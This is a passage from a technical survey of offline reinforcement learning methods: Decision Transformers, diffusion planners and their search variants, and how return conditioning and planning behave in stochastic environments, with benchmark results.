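In a task called Key-to-Door, a player starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and ends in a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the player picked up the key. Chen and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on runs of random moves, and about 3% of such runs succeed.

The Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time when trained on 1,000 random runs and 94.6% when trained on 10,000. Conservative Q-learning reached only about 13% in both cases. It learns values by passing them back from each state to the one before, so the reward has to pass through many states before it affects the value of picking up the key. The Decision Transformer avoids this problem because its labels pair the first action directly with the final result.

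This result comes mostly from the labels rather than the transformer. Cloning only the successful runs worked just as well, reaching 95.1% with the larger dataset and 69.9% with the smaller one.

A similar test on Hopper withheld all rewards until the end of each run. On the medium-expert data, the Decision Transformer's score barely changed, from 107.6 to 107.3, while conservative Q-learning's fell from 111.0 to 9.0.

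### Adding predictions of returns and states

Chen and colleagues altered the Key-to-Door network so that it also predicted the return, making it a critic, a network that estimates how well an episode is going. Its predicted chance of success changed during the episode, and its attention was strongest on the moments when the player picked up the key or reached the door. They tested how accurate the predictions were but did not use them to choose actions.

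The Decision Transformer paper briefly reports that predicting states or returns did not improve the model's scores. Explicit forecasts may be of little use to a network that only has to imitate actions at a given level of return. A planner does have to predict states, because it must work out where each action leads before choosing the next one.

A network that predicts returns has another use, which is to set its own target. Chen and colleagues needed this for an example about finding the shortest path through a network of 20 points. Each step costs 1 point, so the best return depends on the length of the shortest path, which is the very thing the system is supposed to find. They therefore had the network predict a probability for each possible return and multiplied it by a preference for short paths:

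weight of a k-step path = p(k steps) × (11 − k)¹⁰

where 10 is the maximum length. Suppose the network gives a 3-step path a probability of 2% and a 5-step path a probability of 10%. The preference multiplies the odds of the shorter path by (8/6)¹⁰, or about 18, which makes it 3.6 times as likely as the longer one. A 1-step path that the network considers impossible keeps a weight of zero. The system samples a length from these weights and then generates an action to match.

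After training on 1,000 random walks, the system found paths close to the shortest possible. In 15.8% of cases, it joined pieces of different walks into a path not in the data. The main experiments used targets chosen by hand instead of this procedure.

### Multi-game Decision Transformers

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to 41 Atari games with a single network of 200 million parameters. Hand-picked targets would be awkward because a good return in one game can be terrible in another. The network therefore uses the screen to predict a distribution over returns first, and then predicts an action. It also predicts the reward, but not the next screen, which would have required a larger model.

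At every step, the system samples a target with probability proportional to

p(R | history) × exp(κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

where R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest returns considered and κ is 10. The exponential multiplies the weight of the highest return by about 22,000 relative to the lowest, while the first factor rules out returns that the network considers implausible. This is the same exponential weighting as in control as inference, but applied to a predicted total instead of a predicted run. The system also has no need to subtract rewards from an old target. After a costly mistake, the network can predict lower returns, and the next target will fall with them.

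*Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) draws the same contrast with the original system, where a person specifies the target. Either way, the system is still a policy, because it chooses among possible totals without generating the events that would lead to them.

The training data covered 4.1 billion steps of play, from beginner to expert. Across the games, the network reached 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for the data, and it beat a cloned policy in 31 of the 41 games. Networks trained on a single game did better still. Lee and colleagues repeated the cloning test with a smaller network of 40 million parameters. Training the clone on only the best 10% of runs improved it, but the Decision Transformer trained on all of them did better. For these results, each method was trained only once because training took so long.

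### Putting the future back in

A return describes the future only vaguely, since very different runs can have the same total reward. *DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the return with a forecast. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of model that predicts a compressed summary of the future instead of every detail.

One encoder summarises the last 20 steps of states and actions, and another summarises the 20 steps that start at the present. A predictor learns to map the first summary to a probability distribution over the second. The system samples one forecast from this distribution and uses it to rescale and shift the features inside a Decision Transformer, which then outputs an action. This first stage of training needs no rewards. For a new task, the system collects some runs in the environment, and a critic helps fine-tune the policy.

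DT-JEPA uses its forecasts when acting. In one test on Walker2d, Ni and colleagues kept the history fixed and sampled three different forecasts, which led to clearly different distributions of actions. But DT-JEPA uses whichever forecast it samples, without scoring it or comparing it with others, and the critic isn't used after fine-tuning. The predictor forecasts what usually follows a given history, not what would follow a particular action, so it isn't a world model in the narrow sense. DT-JEPA is therefore a policy conditioned on forecasts it generates itself.

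The forecasts seem to help. On new tasks such as running backwards or jumping, the full system averaged 87.3, while an ordinary Decision Transformer averaged 66.6. Some of this gain comes from the critic, as removing it lowered the average to 80.4. The test may also favour forecasts, because returns measured under an old reward are probably a poor guide to a new one.

A proof in the paper's appendix shows that, with unlimited data, the best policy under the first stage's imitation loss would ignore the forecast and clone the recorded behaviour. Each forecast depends only on the history and random noise, so it adds no information about the recorded action beyond what is in the history. This makes the gain harder to explain, but it may come from features that the network learns while predicting, which could help when data are limited or the task changes.

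Related systems use their predictions differently. As Ni and colleagues describe it, TD-JEPA (2026) uses a predictor to train a family of policies in advance. Given a new reward function, it looks up the matching policy, so it finishes predicting before it acts. The Pretrained Decision Transformer (2023) trains on summaries of what happened next. When it acts, it generates summaries of possible futures and uses predicted returns to select a desirable one. This makes it close to a planner, even though it never turns the summaries back into states.

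## Does a diffusion planner search, or does it only sample?

The published algorithm for Diffuser, the original diffusion planner, only samples. It generates one plan, steering it towards a high return or a goal while removing the noise, and does not compare it with other finished plans. Several later systems do search, either by drawing many plans and keeping the best or by building a tree of partly finished plans.

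An optimiser tends to find a learned model's mistakes. This problem shaped the Trajectory Transformer, and Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) also started from it in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. They wanted sampling a trajectory from the model to be nearly the same operation as planning one, so that there would be no separate optimiser to exploit the model.

### How Diffuser builds a plan

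A Diffuser plan is an array with one column per time step. Each column holds a state and an action:

τ = (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …, (s_T, a_T)

The network removes noise from all the columns at once. Janner and colleagues avoid working from left to right because a good decision can depend on the future. If the robot has to be at the charger at step 100, that should influence its first push.

Each denoising step uses only nearby columns, so it can smooth out an impossible jump between neighbouring positions but can't fix the whole route. Over many steps, the corrections spread along the array until the whole plan is consistent. The plan's length depends only on the length of the noise array the system starts with, so an engineer can change it after training. Janner and colleagues used plans of 32 timesteps for walking and running and 384 for the largest maze.

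Without steering, the network generates runs that resemble the log. To get something more useful, Diffuser samples from an altered distribution:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) · h(τ)

Here p(τ) is the learned distribution of trajectories, and h(τ) is larger for plans that suit the task. If h is the exponential of the total reward, this is the formula from control as inference. It has the same weakness in a random environment. The array contains predicted states as well as actions, so steering can raise the predicted reward by making the predicted outcomes luckier, without improving the actions.

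Guidance is the method for sampling from p̃ when the task is to collect reward. A small example shows what it does. Suppose the recorded speeds at some point follow a bell curve centred on 2 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that log h rises by 1 for each extra metre per second. Multiplying the two gives another bell curve, centred on

2 + 0.5² × 1 = 2.25

If the standard deviation were 0.1, the centre would move only to 2.01. So the reward changes the plan most where the recorded behaviour varied most.

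Diffuser applies the same rule, mean plus variance times gradient, at every denoising step, using the variance of that step's noise. The gradient comes from a second network, J, which predicts the return of a noisy plan. To choose an action, the system does the following:

1. It observes the current state and fills the array with random noise.
2. The main network predicts the mean μ of a slightly cleaner array.
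3. The system shifts that mean to μ + αΣ∇J(μ), where Σ is the variance of the step and α sets the strength of the guidance.
4. It samples the next array around the shifted mean.
5. It overwrites the first state in the array with the robot's real state.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the noise is gone, then executes the first action and starts again.

On the walking and running tasks, the loop has 20 denoising steps, so it needs far fewer passes through the network than the original Trajectory Transformer. The rule for shifting the mean is an approximation that requires h to be fairly smooth.

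Diffuser also uses step 5 to reach goals. Janner and colleagues treat planning like inpainting, in which a diffusion model fills in the missing part of a picture so that it fits the rest. They fix the first state to the robot's position and the last state to the goal, and overwrite both entries after every denoising step. The network fills in the route between them. Here, h is zero for any plan that does not contain the fixed entries.

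### What Diffuser achieved

The comparisons below use two offline methods that learn value functions and do no planning: conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL).

| Tasks | Diffuser | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, fixed goal | 119.5 | 7.7 | 47.0 |
| Maze2D, new goal each episode | 129.4 | – | 16.9 |
| Block stacking | 54.4 | 8.1 | – |
| Walking and running | 77.5 | 77.6 | 77.0 |

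The mazes give a reward only at the goal, which can be hundreds of steps away. Diffuser planned a route by inpainting, followed it to the end without replanning, and scored higher than the controller that produced the data. When the goal changed every episode, Janner and colleagues reused the trained network and fixed a different final state. IQL's score fell sharply, even though they retrained it to take the goal as an input.

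In the block-stacking tasks, a simulated robot arm builds towers, and a perfectly executed stack scores 100. One network, trained on 10,000 demonstrations, handled three tasks. For two of them, Janner and colleagues combined a guide that favours the right final arrangement with another that keeps the arm in contact with the block it is moving. CQL scored 0 on both, while Diffuser scored 45.6 and 58.9.

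The remaining task was to build a tower of any kind, as tall as possible. Diffuser scored 58.7 without a guide, by generating runs like the demonstrations. It predicted a future but did not steer it or choose it over another, so on this task it was imitating the demonstrations rather than planning. As with the Trajectory Transformer, whether the system is a planner depends on more than its trained weights.

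On the walking and running tasks, Diffuser did about as well as the value-based methods and slightly worse than the Trajectory Transformer, which averaged 78.9. Other planners already did well on these tasks with shorter plans, so a method for making long plans could improve the results only a little.

### The same network failed inside an ordinary optimiser

Janner and colleagues also tried using Diffuser as a world model for a conventional optimiser called MPPI. MPPI makes many randomly altered copies of an action sequence, predicts the result of each, and averages the copies, giving more weight to the better ones. With Diffuser supplying the predictions, MPPI did no better than random actions. Diffuser itself scored 77.5 after training on the same kind of data.

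The Diffuser paper concludes that Diffuser works because it joins modelling and planning, not because it predicts more accurately. The paper gives no scores for this test, so the result is hard to examine. Still, it counts against the natural view that a trajectory model contains a general-purpose simulator that any planning method could use.

One likely reason for the failure is that MPPI's randomly altered pushes, like the full-force push in the earlier example, are unlike anything in the log. When Diffuser generates its own plans, it produces actions and states together and stays closer to the combinations in the log.

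The optimiser can also cause failure. In the mazes, Janner and colleagues gave MPPI the true simulator, so it made no prediction errors, and it still scored only 16.2. Randomly changing a sequence of pushes rarely produces one that reaches a goal hundreds of steps away. This doesn't explain the failures on walking and running tasks, where rewards come at nearly every step.

D-MPC, a later system, shows that diffusion models can work inside a fairly ordinary optimiser if the candidate actions also come from a learned model. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) describes it as having one diffusion model that proposes sequences of actions and another that predicts the states they lead to. D-MPC scores the proposals by predicted return and picks the best. *Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2024) tests the system's parts separately on walking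 and running, starting from an older planner that averaged 33.13. The average rose to 52.93 with a diffusion model proposing actions and a simpler selection procedure, and only to 53.32 when a diffusion model made the predictions as well.

Better candidates therefore mattered much more than better predictions. Similarly, TAP, the faster successor to the Trajectory Transformer, scored lower when its candidates no longer followed the logged behaviour.

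### Which methods count as search?

Explicit search requires a procedure outside the network that generates several candidate futures, scores them and selects one. A planner can also steer a single predicted future, so not every planner searches. Diffusion methods cover the whole range:

| Method | What it generates | How it chooses | Planner? | Explicit search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | Actions only | Samples an action, or picks the best of several | No | No |
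| Conditioning on a return | One future | Requests a high return | Yes, but disputable | No |
| Gradient guidance | One future | Nudges it towards a higher return | Yes | No, but disputable |
| Selection | Many complete futures | Keeps the one with the highest score | Yes | Yes |
| Tree search | Many partial futures | Extends the promising ones and returns to others | Yes | Yes |

A diffusion policy predicts no states, but it can still compare actions. *FlowRL* (2026) describes a common procedure in which the system samples several actions, estimates the value of each and takes the best. This resembles the Trajectory Transformer with a one-step horizon and is a policy for the same reason. Diffusion policies can also use gradients of the value to steer an action during denoising, although *FlowRL* notes that the simplest way to do this gives biased samples.

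### Is conditioning a plan on a return still planning?

The Decision Diffuser is a borderline case. In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) trained a diffusion model to generate future states given a desired return. A separate network, the inverse dynamics model, infers which action leads from the current state to the next planned state. The robot executes that action, then the system plans again.

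Ajay and colleagues left actions out of the diffusion model because actions are often discrete and joint forces change more abruptly than positions. Leaving them out also makes the plan easy to identify, since the system must specify where the robot should be next before it can choose an action.

The Decision Diffuser needs no separate return predictor. During training, it sometimes hides the requested return, so one network learns to remove noise both with and without the request. When planning, the system calculates both versions and exaggerates the difference:

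noise estimate = ε(no request) + ω · [ε(request) − ε(no request)]

This technique is called classifier-free guidance. With ω = 1, it is ordinary conditioning. Ideally, it raises the p(R | s, a) factor in Bayes' rule to the power ω. At the junction in the maze, conditioning on success gave a 56% chance of turning right. With ω = 2, the weights become 0.2 × 0.5² for right and 0.8 × 0.1² for left, so the chance rises to 86%. With ω = 3, it is 97%. A larger ω therefore reduces the influence of the logged robot's habit of turning left.

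The Decision Diffuser and the Decision Transformer both take a requested return, and neither compares alternatives. However, the Decision Diffuser generates a future that fits the request and gets its action from that future, while the Decision Transformer outputs the action directly. This difference makes the Decision Diffuser a planner, though it plans only by steering the generated future towards the requested return. DT-JEPA also generates a forecast before acting, but it does not steer the forecast towards anything.

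The predicted states may be useful as well as visible. Ajay and colleagues also built a diffusion policy that receives the current state and target return but generates only the current action:

| Hopper data | Diffusion policy with a target return | Decision Diffuser |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 105.6 | 111.8 |
| Medium | 54.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium-replay | 66.5 | 100.0 |

The two systems also use different network architectures, so planning may not explain the whole gap. The Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 across all nine walking and running datasets.

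A request can specify something other than a return, such as a gait. Ajay and colleagues trained the system on separate recordings of a four-legged robot bounding and pacing, then requested both gaits at once by adding the two requests' effects on the noise estimate. The generated run switched between the gaits, and a classifier labeled roughly 60% of its time steps as one gait and 40% as the other.

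### Guidance can get stuck

Gradient guidance is better described as local optimisation mixed with sampling than as search. It is closer to search than sampling alone, because following a gradient uphill is a standard method of optimisation. One could also treat the successive arrays as candidates, each an improvement on the last. But the early arrays are mostly noise, not futures that a robot could carry out, and the loop never rejects one array in favour of another.

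Local optimisation can lead to a nearby peak that is not the highest. Jeon, Min and Park (2025) built a task around this problem in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*. A robot arm has to decide where to put some blocks, and the reward has a low, wide peak at one location and a higher, narrower peak at another. Diffuser with gradient guidance scored 31.1. Drawing several guided plans and keeping the best scored only 35.7, because most of the plans climbed the same wide peak.

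The Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner scored 66.8. It first generates varied parent plans, using a repulsive force to push them apart. It then cuts each parent at a random point, keeps the part before the cut, and adds noise to the rest. It removes this noise with guidance towards the reward to produce a child plan, and finally selects the plan with the highest score.

Most of the gain on this task came from the second stage. The score fell to 35.5 without the child plans but was still 66.6 without the repulsive force. Jeon and colleagues explain that guidance starting from pure noise can lead to a poor solution before the plan takes shape. A child plan instead starts from a plan that already resembles a real trajectory.

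In another task, a ball has to pick up hidden gold on its way through a maze. The average scores with a fixed final goal were 6.8 for Diffuser, 21.1 for selecting among plans and 43.7 for the tree. All three used networks that had never been trained to collect gold.

### Searching a tree of partial plans

Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly extends a promising branch, estimates how it would turn out, and uses the result to decide where to search next. It normally branches on single actions, which is awkward when an action can vary continuously, such as a push with any force and direction. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (Yoon, Cho and colleagues, 2025) instead branches on the strength of the guidance.

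Their system divides a plan into segments, such as five segments for 500 time steps. It denoises the early segments faster, so that the later ones can depend on them. Each round of the search then has four steps:

1. The search picks a partial plan, balancing good scores so far against plans it has rarely tried.
2. It generates the next segment with a chosen level of guidance. With no guidance, the segment imitates the data, which helps exploration. With strong guidance, it heads for the goal.
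3. It completes the rest of the plan roughly, by skipping most of the denoising steps, and scores the result.
4. It passes the score back to every partial plan that led there.

A poor score makes the search less likely to continue along that branch, but it can go back to an earlier segment and try something else. The success rates in mazes with a simple ball were:

| Maze | One Diffuser plan | Best of many plans | Greedy tree search | Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion |
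|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 58% | 60% | 62% | 100% |
| Large | 44% | 34% | 40% | 98% |
| Giant | 0% | 4% | 0% | 100% |

Drawing many plans used about as many denoising steps as the full tree search, so the gain did not come simply from more computation. The greedy version kept the best segment at each branching point and couldn't go back, and giving it 20 options per branch instead of 5 did not help. A hand-written controller moved the ball along the planned route, so these results mostly measure the quality of the routes.

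The tree does not account for all of the system's success. When Yoon and colleagues denoised all the segments at the same rate, success in the giant maze fell from 100% to 18%. When they treated the whole plan as a single segment in the large maze, which appears to leave no partial plans to revisit, the system still succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 34% for sampling many plans.

Search also takes time. With five segments, planning in the large maze took 65 seconds on average. Yoon and colleagues suggest using the slow search only for difficult decisions and having the system learn from its past searches.

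Work from 2026 continues to separate search from generation. *Plan First, Diffuse Later* (2026) explicitly searches a graph for a rough route, then guides a diffusion model to fill in the details. *ChronoForest* (2026) grows several trees of plan segments and estimates how many steps remain to each target. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) doesn't use a search tree. Instead, it checks how well the diffusion model can reconstruct its own plan, and treats a large error as a sign that the plan is unlike the data. Most of these methods plan with a few numbers, such as positions, but *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (2026) plans with sequences of images.

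### Selection usually beat guidance

Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of these choices in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, training and testing over 6,000 diffusion models. Their best overall design draws 50 unguided plans, scores each with a separate network, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Like the Decision Diffuser, it plans only states and works out the action afterwards. It also skips time steps, for example planning every fifteenth state in a maze, so a short plan reaches further ahead.

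They then replaced the selection step with other methods. For each group of tasks, the table shows each method's average with its best spacing between planned states, except for the robotic hand, where the spacing was fixed.

| Method | Maze2D | Kitchen | Robotic hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 50 plans and select | 163.6 | 83.8 | 69.5 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 93.5 | 88.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient guidance | 127.3 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
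| One unguided plan | 58.8 | 64.5 | 60.9 |

In Maze2D, selection scored nearly three times as high as a single unguided plan. Kitchen was the exception. In this task, a simulated arm has to complete several tasks such as opening cupboards, and classifier-free guidance did best, while gradient guidance did slightly worse than no guidance.

Lu and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the log contains many nearly optimal runs. Maze2D has many, while most runs in Kitchen are poor. If 2% of unguided plans are good, for example, a set of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, but if only 0.1% are good, the chance falls to 5%. Guidance can push a plan towards a result that unguided sampling would almost never produce.

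The robotic hand results also fit the hypothesis, but only weakly. On data from expert policies, selection averaged 115.4 and classifier-free guidance 111.7, and most of that difference came from one task, hammering a nail. On the lower-quality data, the two were almost equal.

The same arithmetic may explain why drawing many plans worked for Lu and colleagues but not for Yoon and colleagues. A plan for a giant maze has to get many turns right, so any one sample could be very unlikely to be good. A tree search can keep the first few turns and try again from there. The systems also differ in their networks, scoring methods and data, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

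With selection, an engineer also doesn't have to choose a guidance strength or a target return, both of which Lu and colleagues had to tune for classifier-free guidance. But the system has to generate 50 plans for every decision instead of one.

Guidance is more useful when the objective is new. Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, combined guidance and selection on a four-legged robot and tested each separately in simulation. When the objective was to save energy, a single unguided plan had a penalty of 0.825. Selecting from 100 plans reduced the penalty to 0.626, guiding one plan reduced it to 0.519, and doing both reduced it to 0.482. A diffusion policy had a penalty of 0.774, slightly better than the single unguided plan, so on this task predicting the future helped only when the system used the prediction to guide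 or select a plan.

Their planner also ran on a real robot at 50 decisions per second. It used ten denoising steps, reused parts of earlier plans, and started computing the next plan while carrying out the current one. It could lower the robot's body from 25 to 18 centimetres while walking, although the original training data contained no transitions between those heights.

### Where planners beat diffusion policies

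Lu and colleagues also compared their planner with diffusion policies that use learned value functions:

| Tasks | Best diffusion policy | Diffusion planner |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 66.6 | 83.8 |
| Maze2D | 159.8 | 163.6 |
| Walking and running | 89.1 | 83.5 |
| Robotic hand | 71.0 | 69.5 |

The planner did best on the goal-reaching tasks, including AntMaze, and a policy did best on walking and running. Lu and colleagues argue that reaching a precise goal with few rewards along the way requires looking ahead, while running faster mostly does not.

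The planner's lead varies a lot, however. In Maze2D, it comes entirely from the largest maze, where the planner scored 203.6 and the policy 186.8. The policy did slightly better on the two smaller mazes. This policy does no planning, yet it scored about 40 points more than Diffuser, so Diffuser's original lead over IQL in Maze2D is weaker evidence for planning than it first appeared.

The comparison may also favour the planner. Lu and colleagues tuned their own design extensively but took most of the competing scores from earlier papers. On the robotic hand tasks, where they ran the competitors themselves, the best policy and their planner scored nearly the same. The Decision Diffuser, which generates one future without comparing it with alternatives, scored 71.2 on these tasks after Lu and colleagues tried 35 combinations of target return and guidance strength for each task.

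## When do searching and conditioning choose different actions?

In a maze with no randomness, a planner and a Decision Transformer can turn different ways at the first junction and both reach the charger. The difference reduces reward when outcomes depend partly on luck, or when no single recorded run contains the best route. D4RL and the nearly deterministic Atari games barely test how methods handle luck, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck*.

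### A safe payment and two gambles

Suppose a system must choose once among three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 4. The first gamble gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. The second gamble gives 10 with probability 0.6 and −100 otherwise, for an average of −34. The logged actor chose all three equally often, and the trajectory model has learned every probability perfectly.

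The table shows what four rules do when they can choose between the safe action and one of the gambles.

| Rule | Safe action or gamble one? | Safe action or gamble two? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on a return of 10 | Gamble | Gamble |
| Sample each action ten times and keep the best future | Gamble 65% of the time | Gamble over 99.9% of the time |
| Judge each action by its likeliest outcome | Safe | Gamble |
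| Average the outcomes of each action | Safe | Safe |

Conditioning on a return of 10 always selects a gamble because no safe run returned 10. With all three actions available, it selects gamble one in a seventh of cases and gamble two in the rest, and loses 29 points on average. Conditioning on a return of 4 would select the safe action, but the engineer would have to know to request 4.

Keeping the best sampled future goes wrong because ten samples of gamble one include at least one win with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. More searching makes this worse, since the probability rises to 99.5% with 50 samples. The planner that Lu and colleagues recommend can make the same error because it draws 50 plans and scores each one together with its predicted states. A plan that contains a lucky state therefore gets a high score.

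The Trajectory Transformer's released code is closer to the third rule, because it follows only the most probable value of each state dimension. But it averages over possible rewards and returns, so its choice depends on when the gamble's outcome is revealed. If the payment arrives together with the action, the code averages it and chooses the safe action. If the gamble first leads to a "won" or "lost" state and the payment comes one step later, a two-step plan follows the more likely state and values gamble two as if it always paid 10. The beam search avoids this mistake only if gamble two has already been dropped from the beam because of its averaged return-to-go.

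Averaging over chance outcomes is the only one of these rules that chooses the right action in both cases, and it doesn't require a planner. A value function learns the average during training, and a planner can estimate it at decision time by sampling each action many times. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) state the general principle that a good policy maximises over its actions and averages over everything it does not control. A planner that maximises over both can do worse than a policy that follows this principle.

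Averaging gets harder as plans get longer. If every step has two possible results, a 15-step plan has 32,768 possible futures. A planner that averages over fixed sequences of actions will also undervalue actions that reveal information. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a light that shows which of two doors is open. A robot that presses the button and looks at the light always gets through, but any fixed sequence gets through half the time, with or without pressing the button. Paster and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own earlier method, which plans sequences of actions that cannot react to events.

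### How much chance can return conditioning tolerate?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound for tasks that are almost deterministic. Let ε be the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, α the fraction of logged runs that achieved the requested return from a given start, and H the number of steps. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. If the control loop subtracts rewards from the target as it goes, then

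requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

In a 10-step task with a maximum score of 10 points and a 0.1% chance of a surprise at each step, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points if one run in ten achieved the requested return. If only one run in 100 achieved it, the bound is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum score. Requesting rare returns is risky because many of them may be due to luck.

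Requesting a lower return does not always help. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task in which the only possible returns are 0 and 1. In one version, the good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad action 10%, but the logged actor chose the good action in only 10% of runs and the bad action in the rest. Out of 100 runs, each action then accounts for nine successes, so a policy conditioned on success picks each action half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, while always picking the good action would succeed 90% of the time. Requesting a return of 0, the only other option, gives a worse result.

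Good runs can also be too rare even when nothing is random. In another of their examples, any target that improves on the logged behaviour appears in fewer than one run in 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps. For a 20-step task, that is fewer than one run in ten billion. A method that learns values from individual steps needs only enough examples of each step.

They tested a milder version of this problem with a point that moves around a plane. The data came from a random walk, and the reward was 1 inside a goal region and −1 in a ring around it. A random walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so hardly any run had a positive return. Neither of the two return-conditioned methods learned to get a positive return. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, both did well, though a value-based method did better.

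### Taking luck out of the request

Paster and colleagues work out which requests a conditioned policy can reliably fulfil. With unlimited data, a request is safe only if knowing it would not change the prediction of what the world does next:

p(next state | history, action) = p(next state | history, action, request)

Gamble one fails this test. It wins 10% of the time overall, but 100% of the time among runs with a return of 10, because selecting those runs discards the losing ones.

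Their remedy, ESPER, changes the labels on the training data:

1. One network sorts the recorded runs into clusters. Its training favours clusters that help to predict the actor's actions and penalises clusters that help a second network to predict the next state.
2. A further network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains on these averages instead of the returns of individual runs.

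In the gamble example, the ideal clusters are the three actions, labeled 4, 1 and −34. The highest label that can be requested is now 4, and requesting it leads to the safe action.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a small gambling task, on Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and on a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048. The best possible average score on each is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
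|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives a much lower figure for the Decision Transformer on Connect Four, at most 0.2, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The 2048 result is clearer. Increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of five million frames did not improve the Decision Transformer, which is consistent with the problem being the requested return rather than a lack of data. Conservative Q-learning solves the gambling task without special treatment because its values are already averages.

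ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the world's dynamics, and it trains networks against each other, which can be unstable. Yang and colleagues add that it does not account for random rewards. They also point out that two very different behaviours can have the same average return, and asking for that return then produces a mixture of the two.

Their own method doesn't use return labels. An encoder summarises the future of each run in a variable z, and the policy learns to imitate the actions that went with each z. Training constrains z to carry no information about any reward or next state beyond what the history and the action already provide, so z can record that the actor gambled but not whether the gamble succeeded.

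To act, the system samples many values of z, estimates the average return of each, and conditions the policy on the one with the highest estimate. It therefore compares alternatives at decision time, much as a planner's search does. But each candidate z stands for a way of behaving, and the system never predicts the states that behavior would lead to, so it is still a policy. Yang and colleagues show that, under the constraint, the returns the policy achieves match what it was conditioned on. The system also outperformed the Decision Transformer in environments with a lot of randomness.

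### Planning for the worst case

A planner can separate luck from choice by using one model for the actor and another for the world. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to driving, where the same turn can end in a clear road or a crash depending on what other drivers intend.

One paper argues that both the Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer are too optimistic when an action's outcome is uncertain. In its small example, one action leads to a return of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and another leads to 6 or 4. The second action is better on average and in the worst case. But a Decision Transformer asked for a return of 10 takes the first action, and so does a beam search that considers several possible next states and keeps the highest return.

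The SPLT Transformer planner learns up to 16 codes for ways the car might behave and up to 16 for ways the world might respond. It predicts the result of every combination, at most 256. For each behaviour, it finds the response with the lowest return, then it chooses the behaviour whose lowest return is highest.

In the simplest test, a car follows another along a straight road. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and the rest of the time it speeds away. The following car cannot predict which will happen. It earns reward for the distance it travels and loses 100 points for a crash.

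| System | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, average return of the best logged controller | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
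| SPLT Transformer | 78.5 | 100% |

With the highest target, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. The Trajectory Transformer's result depended on how far the search could stray from the logged behaviour. With the default settings it did little better than cloning, and with looser settings it sometimes chose plans that assumed the leading car would speed away. Villaflor and colleagues could tune both systems, but expect this to be difficult without good prior knowledge of the situations the car will face.

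A worst-case planner compares actions by their worst outcomes, regardless of how likely those outcomes are. In the gamble example, it picks the safe action, whose worst outcome is 4, over the two gambles, whose worst outcomes are 0 and −100. It would still refuse gamble one if that gamble paid 10 with probability 0.99, for an average of 9.9. This caution makes more sense when the bad outcome is a collision, or when an opponent is trying to cause it. Villaflor and colleagues cite an experiment in which the chess performance of MuZero, a planning system, collapsed when its search treated the other player as an unknown part of the environment.

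On NoCrash, a more realistic driving benchmark with dense traffic, the SPLT Transformer completed 96.3% of routes and the Trajectory Transformer 89.0%. But a Decision Transformer with a tuned target reached 96.0%, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which does no planning, reached 99.0%. So separating chance from the agent's choices helped the planner, but a policy built on averaged values did at least as well.

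### Observing an action and setting an action

Averaging the outcomes in a log works only if the averages would still hold when the system makes the choices. They may not hold if the logged actor knew something the system doesn't.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem using two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A sequence model trained on the expert's choices, but not given the prize's location, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

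If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be in box 1, so the model is right to predict a prize with certainty. But if the model picks box 1 by sampling from its own predictions, the choice doesn't depend on where the prize is. The model still predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

The first case is observing an action, and the second is setting it. The usual notation for setting an action is do(a), and the two probabilities are

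p(prize | box 1) = 1

p(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½

The second line averages over where the prize might be, using the probabilities from before anyone chose a box.

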